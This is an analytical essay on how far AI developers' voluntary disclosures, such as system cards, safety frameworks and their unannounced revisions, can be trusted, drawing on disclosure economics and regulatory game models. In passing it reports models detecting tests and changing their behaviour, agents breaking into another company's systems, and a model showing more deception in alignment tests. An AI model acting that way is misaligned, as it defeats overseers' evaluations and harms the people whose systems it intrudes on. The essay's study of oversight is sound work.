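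Approval also happens inside the company. OpenAI has said that it put a Safety Advisory Group in charge of governing all its safety work, with leaders who serve one-year terms and a long-serving employee as chair. David Robinson, who has since resigned, oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Outside testers contribute to some cards, but the company decides whether to invite them and what to publish.

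British government departments have accounting officers, but AI companies are less clear about who is responsible for what. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek for the person accountable for a chatbot's irresponsible behaviour. None of the four companies named anyone at staff, management or board level.

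To check the 98 per cent refusal rate reported on the card in the earlier example, a reader would need the requests, the code that ran and graded them, and access to the same version of the model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, looked for this kind of detail at 13 companies. Most published a wide range of test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score could reflect answers the model saw in training rather than its ability.

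Developers have decent reasons for withholding some of their test material. A list of prompts that might get a model to help with a biological weapon is hazardous, and future models could train on any questions a company publishes. But these reasons support showing the tests to a few trusted outsiders instead of everyone, and they don't apply to most tests of ordinary abilities.

Even a test that anyone can repeat may mislead. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. An outsider who repeated the refusal test exactly might get 98 per cent again and still not know how the model behaves when it does not detect a test.

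### Late and missing cards

Some models have been released without a model card. When Aaronson and Moreno studied the four chatbots, xAI had published no technical documentation for Grok 3, so they had to leave Grok 3 out of that part of the analysis. xAI published some documentation after they had finished.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Both explanations rely on labels the companies applied themselves. People were already using the "experimental" model, and a model behind the frontier can still be the one most customers use.

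In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first version covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. On a natural reading of either version, a company could release a cheaper or weaker model without reporting on it and still keep its commitment.

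### Scores for openness

Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure how much developers disclose. It began in 2023 and consists of 100 questions about what a company has made public. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 questions concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and the rest concern its distribution and use. The researchers approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information on the other six, including Anthropic.

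The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Among companies the Index had scored before, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6.

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much less companies were disclosing, because the Index changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025, making several harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, two of which came joint last. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

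For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to fill in reports and allowed them to include information they had never published. On average, the companies released new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions. The researchers could not compel the companies to answer, but a specific list of questions and the prospect of a public score led them to disclose more than they had volunteered.

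This kind of pressure seems to have limits. Companies remained most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to change that. Five of the best-known developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

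Two of the same researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the study of the White House commitments. By 2024, 16 companies had signed up to eight commitments on matters such as red-teaming, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues divided these into 30 indicators and gave each company one point for every indicator that its own publications showed it had met. The average score was 53 per cent, with a range from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

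Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so these figures do not show that companies broke half their promises. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored 0, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also barely develop models and had few weights to protect. The study is better evidence that the commitments were flawed. The White House announced them without creating any way to monitor them, so two years later outsiders mostly could not tell whether a company had changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, listing what they have done about each part of it.

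### What a safety framework commits a company to

A safety framework should be easier to hold a company to than a general pledge, because the company states in it what it will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published such frameworks, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave their reasons and quoted the passages they relied on, so a company that disagrees can point to the line it thinks they misread.

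Of the twelve companies' frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8, with a median of 18. The benchmark is demanding and came partly from the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, so the absolute scores don't mean very much. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Much of what a typical framework lacked was therefore already in a competitor's.

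The gap between the median score and what the best existing practices would have earned was widest on governance, at 20 per cent against 75. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Several used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and several judged their risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry while each company kept its commitments.

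Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most important actions, including pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say. A company can therefore keep a promise to consider a pause without ever pausing. Developers have a good reason to want flexibility, because they are writing rules for abilities that do not exist yet, and a rigid rule written too early could turn out to be wrong. But flexible wording leaves outsiders with little to check. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for others to hold them to account.

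They scored what companies had written, so a company could do more or less than its framework says. They also recorded whether a commitment was present without judging how good it was.

### How frameworks change between versions

A score of this kind describes one version of a framework, and companies keep revising their frameworks. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions.

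Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, matching each commitment in the earlier text with its counterpart in the later one and looking for new commitments. A commitment is any statement that the company will do something, whether it "must" or only "may". A change is material only if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who has to act, how firm the duty is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

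For every material change, the question was whether somebody who read only the company's account would find out about it. Zhu called a change announced if the account told the reader that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the general class it belonged to, but left out the direction or substance. It was silent if the account did not mention it even in general terms. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

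- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

When OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework with version 2, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and said nothing about 10. The rate of unannounced changes is 57 per cent if partly announced changes are counted as unannounced (the strict rate) and 24 per cent if they are not (the lenient rate).

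| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised list | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Itemised list | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised list | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised list | 81 | 67% | 42% |
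| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | Itemised list | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, the strict rate was 64 per cent and the lenient rate 30 per cent. The other four revisions Zhu traced were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them. They have no rate, so the averages leave out their 88 material changes.

Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, described as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version said only "from historical rates", and the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. Version 2 replaced this promise with a clause about third-party evaluation that left the matter to OpenAI's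 discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (three-quarters) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 entirely new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to just under half. Some of the weakening may have been sensible, since a company can discover that one of its rules doesn't work. It is more awkward for the companies that, by the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions.

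One explanation Zhu considers comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. In a large organisation nobody knows about everything, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and miss the rest. That would explain patchy announcements, but not why companies leave out bad news more often than good. They would do so if they advertised what they add and kept quiet about what they loosen, but the same pattern might arise because staff are proud of their new work. Zhu does not claim to know the motive.

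The main weakness of the study is that no human other than its author, Zhu, coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first pass and several re-runs, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 as a check. Anthropic is one of the companies studied, although its results are unremarkable. The two checking models agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material. Agreement on whether the company had announced them was only 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partly announced, which affects only the strict rate. The lenient rate of 30 per cent is therefore the safer figure, though the checkers' strict rates for the sample (52 and 55 per cent) were also close to Zhu's 58.

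The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20. Nobody has done a similar count for other industries' standards, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. California and the European Union already require developers to explain revisions, but both accept a general explanation.

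### Why OpenAI's lead writer of safety reports resigned

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and led the writing of the safety reports. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that he had resigned because the company was rushing from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him describing a culture that starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

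Robinson specifically criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he thought that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

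OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. There was some evidence that it holds models back, since five days before the essay appeared it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests and shown more deception, according to Jain.

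Robinson's account is useful, although he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and people who resign in public usually want to persuade. It covers something system cards rarely do. A card can report every test accurately and still omit that the person in charge of writing it thought the company was moving too fast. Readers learned that about OpenAI after 12 launches, when Robinson left and wrote about it.

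### What outsiders gain from voluntary publication

The best argument for voluntary publication is that it lets outsiders catch contradictions, which are much harder to find when a company publishes nothing. Google DeepMind published both versions of a threshold and an announcement saying it had sharpened the threshold, so Zhu could show that the company had dropped a number from it. The Midas Project, a non-profit group, similarly logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies never announced. These critics relied on dated texts, as MPs relied on old transcripts in the phone-hacking affair.

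Publication also makes it harder for other companies to claim that something is impossible. Once Anthropic has described the job of an executive responsible for risk, its competitors cannot easily argue that such a description can't be written. Stelling and colleagues' suggested improvements rely on this kind of comparison, and they would have had far less to compare if only one or two developers had published frameworks.

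AI developers can ignore what critics find, and they can also make checking harder. On nine occasions, a developer changed a framework but kept the same web address or version label, so two people could have different documents with the same name. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

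*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review that the state's governor requested, concluded that developers should publish more but that publication alone is not enough. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their systems to clear standards and independent evaluators can check it, with legal protection for the evaluators and for whistleblowers inside the companies.

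Developers can do some of this without a law. Anthropic has published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for five of the seven revisions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history left two unannounced by the strict measure. A redline doesn't mark which edits matter, but readers can use it to judge for themselves. Anthropic did not publish one for the policy's largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, which among other changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

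## When a company's own account is believable

Outsiders can check only part of what AI developers publish, but a company's account can sometimes be believable even though the company chose what to include. Economists have studied when a seller who knows more than its customers will tell them the truth without being legally required to. This depends on what customers can check and what they conclude when the seller says nothing.

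### Why nearly every firm would publish

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that could each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie on the label, but may leave it blank or write something vague such as "at least six". Grossman argued that buyers should assume an unlabeled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said so. For the same reason, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by printing the true number.

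The same reasoning works for safety scores. Suppose AI developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and customers prefer safer developers. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or keep quiet, but cannot publish a false one. If every developer kept quiet, customers would assume each had the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The rest would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. The remaining average would fall to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

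Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data but not falsify it. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very bad news. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

Grossman's argument implies that a law against false statements would be enough, and that a law forcing companies to publish would add little. It assumes that outsiders can easily verify a statement, as they can the weight of a diamond, and that publishing costs almost nothing. If publishing costs more, unravelling stops early. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* models a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the price of an audit or the value of the information to competitors. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10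 points, those below 20 stay silent. The silent group averages 10, so a developer with a score of exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or stays silent.

### When outsiders cannot tell what a firm knows

A firm may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell them apart from managers who are withholding bad news.

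Suppose that only half of the developers have run the safety test. Those with evidence will publish it if their score is above some threshold, t, and stay silent if it is below. Two kinds of developer are then silent:

- Developers without evidence make up 0.5 of the total, and their true scores average 50.
- Developers hiding a score below t make up 0.5 × t/100 of the total, and their scores average t/2.

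Customers who see no score will estimate the average of this mixed group:

estimate = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing by switching between publishing and silence, so the estimate must equal t. Multiplying both sides by the bottom of the fraction gives 25 + t²/400 = 0.5t + t²/200, which simplifies to:

0.5t + t²/400 = 25

The positive solution is about 41.4, so a developer with evidence of a score of 5 says nothing, and customers treat it as a 41. Customers are right about the silent group on average, because the hidden scores average about 21 and the untested developers average 50. But they cannot tell which developers are which, so the untested ones get a worse reputation than they deserve and those hiding low scores get a better one.

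The threshold falls slowly as evidence becomes more common. If 90 per cent of developers had run the test, those scoring below about 24 would still hide their results, and even at 99 per cent those below 9 would. These are the developers the public would most want to know about. If every developer were required to run the test, and the public knew this, unravelling would return even if publication stayed voluntary.

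Without such a rule, a developer can avoid the problem by not testing. Sellers may decline to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985, cited in Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*). A company can also hide part of a record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a trading record of unknown length, whose owner can leave out low returns by pretending the record is shorter. An AI developer that tested twelve versions of a model could similarly report on only three.

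### Claims that nobody can check

The discussion so far has assumed that every published score is true. Grossman pointed out that doctors can disclose which medical school they attended or how many malpractice suits they have faced, but a patient cannot easily verify the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", partly because nobody has said what "best" means. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no effort to make and cannot be checked.

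Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey information if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. Suppose a developer wants customers to believe its score is 10 points higher than it is, but no more, because customers who rely on its product too heavily will get hurt and blame the company. Customers would not believe a precise claim, since they know the developer exaggerates, but they can believe a vague one. Developers below 30 say "fair" and those above 30 say "good", and customers take these to mean 15 and 65. A developer with a score of exactly 30 would like customers to think 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so no developer gains by using the wrong word.

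If a developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, its words convey no information. The same is true of a developer that wants the highest possible rating regardless of the truth, because every such developer would say "good".

Company reports usually mix statements that outsiders can check with statements they can't. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (2024) describes corporate communication as ranging from content that is easy to verify, through reports that may be fraudulent, to information that nobody can verify. One page of a system card could contain a score on a public benchmark, a refusal rate on private prompts and a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

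Grossman also proposed a remedy for products whose quality is hard to describe. A carmaker cannot easily prove that it built a car well, but the buyer can see whether the car breaks down, so the carmaker can promise to pay if it does. Buyers should then be suspicious of anyone who offers less than a full warranty. An AI developer could accept liability for harm its model causes. This might work for ordinary faults, such as leaking a customer's records, but it would work much less well for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the harm from an AI model often depends on what its users try to do.

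### How people interpret silence

Unravelling also requires readers to treat silence as bad news. Jin and colleagues tested whether people do this in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, with 324 participants, mostly undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and the other member, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Since everyone knew this, a sender with any number above 1 should have reported it.

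Roughly 95 per cent of senders whose number was 4 or 5 reported it, but only 44.5 per cent of those with a 2 and 11 per cent of those with a 1 did. Hiding a 2 was sensible because, without feedback, receivers who saw no number guessed about 2.25 on average, so silence earned the sender more than reporting it. The same thing happened in a version with numbers from 1 to 10, where receivers guessed 3.4 after silence and the true average was 2.6.

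Jin and colleagues tried several ways to make the receivers more suspicious. Paying them ten times as much did not change the size of their mistakes. Some participants played both roles, and many who hid low numbers shrewdly as senders were still too trusting as receivers. Showing receivers statistics on how often senders had hidden each number didn't help. Receivers improved only when they learned the true number after every round, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high.

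Customers of AI companies rarely learn what a developer left out of a system card, so the rounds without feedback are the better comparison. Journalists and corporate buyers are probably more suspicious than undergraduates, and Jin and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may differ outside the laboratory. But the participants had an unusually easy task, because they knew that the sender had a number and had chosen not to report it. Readers of a system card often don't know this.

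### When misreporting pays

If readers cannot catch a misleading report, a penalty might still deter the company from writing one. Misreporting pays when:

gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by leaving a bad test result out of its system card and launching on time, and that the penalty is $100 million. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $10 million, so the developer expects to profit from hiding the result. It breaks even at 20 per cent. If the chance of detection were 2 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the developer.

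It also matters when the detection happens. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) analyses a proposer who gains only if an auditor misses the problem and accepts the proposal, so a proposer who fails the audit loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to write, misreporting stops paying when:

probability of detection × (gain + penalty) ≥ gain

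In the example above, an auditor needs to catch about 17 per cent of misleading reports if it checks before launch, compared with 20 per cent if it checks afterwards. The difference is much larger if the penalty is small. If a launch is worth $20 million, a $5 million penalty would not deter the developer when the check comes after launch, even if detection were certain. A check before launch would deter it with the same penalty if the auditor caught 80 per cent of misleading reports.

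*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to India's data-protection law. A company that ignores the law saves 100 million rupees a year, but risks the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and another billion in damage to its reputation. With a 15 per cent chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, more than five times the saving. The company would comply at any chance above 2.9 per cent, so the paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

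That conclusion is probably right for the numbers in the example, but the calculation assumes that the regulator always imposes the maximum fine. If the fine were a tenth of that, the break-even chance would rise to 8 per cent. If the company's reputation with customers also did not suffer, the break-even chance would be 40 per cent.

Penalties can also lead firms to disclose less. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models American securities law, under which investors who bought shares while a firm was hiding bad news can claim damages. In the model, larger damages or a higher chance of detection sometimes led firms to hide more. Dye explains that investors who expect compensation will pay more for a silent firm's shares, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the government should not have this effect, because it does not compensate the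 investors.

A duty to disclose only bad results can leave middling ones hidden. Franke and Simons (2023) modelled an imperfectly enforced rule that required firms below a set value to disclose. Low-value firms disclosed because of the rule and high-value firms volunteered, but those in the middle did not disclose. A law that made AI developers report only severe risks might similarly leave the public knowing little about moderately risky models.

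### Games with users, developers and regulators

The deterrence condition assumes that a regulator will try to catch violations, but regulators have their own incentives. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models these incentives with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful players instead of calculating the best move. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system. Developers decide whether to build it safely, which costs extra. Regulators decide whether to enforce the rules, which also costs more, and they receive funding whenever users adopt AI.

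In the basic version, a regulator that enforces the rules gets the same funding as one that cuts corners but has higher costs. Cutting corners therefore spreads among regulators, however large the fine on developers. Developers then have no reason to build safely, because nobody will impose the fine. Users keep using unsafe AI only if it is still better than nothing.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. When the government rewarded regulators for each unsafe developer they caught, the model often cycled. Enforcement made developers safer, so the rewards ran out and regulators stopped enforcing until unsafe developers came back. The second remedy worked better. Users could see each regulator's reputation and refuse to adopt AI if the regulator was lax, so a lax regulator lost its funding. In simulations where this funding was worth 4 units, users, regulators and developers could settle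 into trust, enforcement and safe development when enforcement cost 0.5. When it cost 5, even attentive users could not make enforcement worthwhile, and some users were worse off than before because they gave up AI that would have benefited them despite being unsafe.

This remedy assumes that users can learn which regulators do their job. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) added commentators, such as journalists, who can pay to investigate developers or regulators, or save the money and risk being wrong. They found that the media could partly substitute for formal regulation, but only if commentators gained more from good investigation than it cost them.

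Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model trust as checking less often. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the user can pay to see whether the developer behaved safely. In one set of simulations, the developer earns 4 units from each sale, building safely costs 0.5 and the fine for an unsafe system is 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one earns 3.5, so being unsafe is more profitable. If users check every time and leave after one bad round, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 in total, an average of 0.39 a round over the ten rounds.

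When the cost of checking was low, developers quickly became safe despite the tiny fine. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less and developers took advantage. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users then stopped using AI. Bashir and colleagues also showed that once all users adopt AI without checking, developers stay safe only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

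In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played the users, developers and regulators in a version of the game, and conditional trust sometimes weakened cooperation. The results depended on which model was used, so this is fairly weak evidence about people.

### How well AI developers fit the assumptions

Scores on public benchmarks fit Grossman's assumptions best. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun the benchmark, so a developer that invented a score would run a considerable risk of being caught, and most large developers publish many such scores. Refusal rates on private prompts are harder to check, and a judgement that the safeguards are adequate resembles the ulcer doctor's claim. Even a repeatable score can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, as Rost noted.

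Readers often do not know which tests a developer has run, as in Dye's model. Safety frameworks help with this, despite their loose wording. If a company has promised to test whether each frontier model can help with biological weapons, and the system card for a new model does not mention the subject, readers know that the company either broke its promise or withheld a result. Promises to test therefore make it harder to hide a bad result by saying nothing. This works only while the promises stay in place, and Zhu found that developers often weaken their commitments without clearly announcing the change.

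The simplest theories cannot explain why developers publish bad news about their models. Smith notes that managers in other industries often disclose bad news too, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), firms disclose bad news because outsiders are uncertain how much disclosure costs the firm. AI companies may have a further motive, since a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model. Such admissions are often believable, but they do not show that the company has admitted everything.

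The assumption that customers will pay for safety fits AI worst. The buyer in Grossman's example wants the apples, but a chatbot subscriber is unlikely to be the victim if a stranger uses the same model to build a weapon, and so has little reason to pay more for a developer that prevents this. xAI released Grok 3 without technical documentation, which would be hard to explain if its customers had assumed the worst about what was missing.

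A regulator's scepticism has more effect than an ordinary reader's. Milgrom's argument also covers a firm trying to persuade a regulator, and an official who has to approve a model before its release can treat every missing result as a failure and refuse approval. An ordinary reader of a system card can be just as suspicious, but that does not hurt the developer unless the reader was going to buy something or can influence people who were.

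Judging by the game models, such a regulator would need a large budget. Alalawi and colleagues think high enforcement costs are plausible for AI, because evaluators need expensive computing hardware and compete with developers for the same experts. They acknowledge that their models leave out most of the race between developers and the option of moving to a country with lighter rules, both of which would probably make safety harder to sustain. Their simulations had 100 developers copying one another, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, and each can lobby its regulator. Users cannot do much of the checking themselves, because dangerous abilities rarely show up in ordinary use.

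## What disclosure rules achieved in other industries

Most customers and investors cannot inspect a company, but they can react to what an inspector or auditor finds. For decades, governments have therefore required businesses to publish information about themselves, often as a cheaper alternative to strict regulation. Researchers have measured the effects in several industries, and not all the results are encouraging.

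### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen American and international policies of this kind, such as company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They found that these policies often fail or even backfire, because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who are supposed to use it. Success depends on what they call an action cycle:

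1. The company publishes the information.
2. Users, such as shoppers or investors, see it and understand it.
3. They make different choices because of it.
4. The company notices the change and works out the reason.
5. The company responds by improving the thing that the policy's designers cared about.

The cycle can break at any step. In the earlier example of the system card that reports a 98 per cent refusal rate, a buyer comparing two AI models would have to find the figure, understand what it covers and choose the other model because of it. The developer would then have to learn why it had lost the sale, and fix its safeguards instead of rewording the card. If each of the four steps after publication had a 70 per cent chance of happening, and the chances were independent, the cycle would finish about a quarter of the time.

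A company that expects customers to react to a disclosure may improve before any of them do, so the absence of visible switching between companies doesn't prove that a disclosure policy has failed.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's board of supervisors voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Health inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year, mostly at random. From January 1998, they left a card after each visit showing an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the numerical score for anything lower.

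Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined hygiene inspection results with tax records of each restaurant's revenue. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, revenue did not respond to changes in a restaurant's hygiene score. Afterwards, A-grade restaurants that had to display the card earned 5.7 per cent more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. B-grade restaurants earned about 0.7 per cent more and C-grade restaurants 1 per cent less.

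Average hygiene scores rose by 5.3 per cent in cities that required restaurants to display their hygiene cards, after Jin and Leslie allowed for two changes in the marking scheme. Scores also rose by 3.9 per cent in cities where display was still voluntary. This fits the unravelling argument, but Jin and Leslie warned that these restaurants may have improved because they expected display to become compulsory.

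Higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more lenient, since a bad grade could now hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, and estimated that the cards had cut them by 20 per cent.

That estimate was influential but probably wrong. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades since the original study, and that people had cited the hospital result in 61 per cent of the policy debates it identified. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the records back to 1983 and found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history just before 1995, apparently caused mainly by eggs from one large ranch. Cases then fell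 steeply across the region. In 1998, when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards, its salmonella rate fell by about 20 per cent, while the rate in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, fell by about 40 per cent.

The original comparison was with the rest of California, including northern counties that the outbreak had missed. It also used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, in roughly this way:

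effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

The second bracket is supposed to remove anything that affected Los Angeles hospitals in general. But in the equation they actually used, Jin and Leslie assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when food-related admissions were falling and the others were rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared. They also applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading policies and found the same improvement there.

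Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, accepted that the decline in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline had begun in 1994, four years before the first card. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, but the supposed benefit appeared across ten counties within the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak is a much better explanation than the grades.

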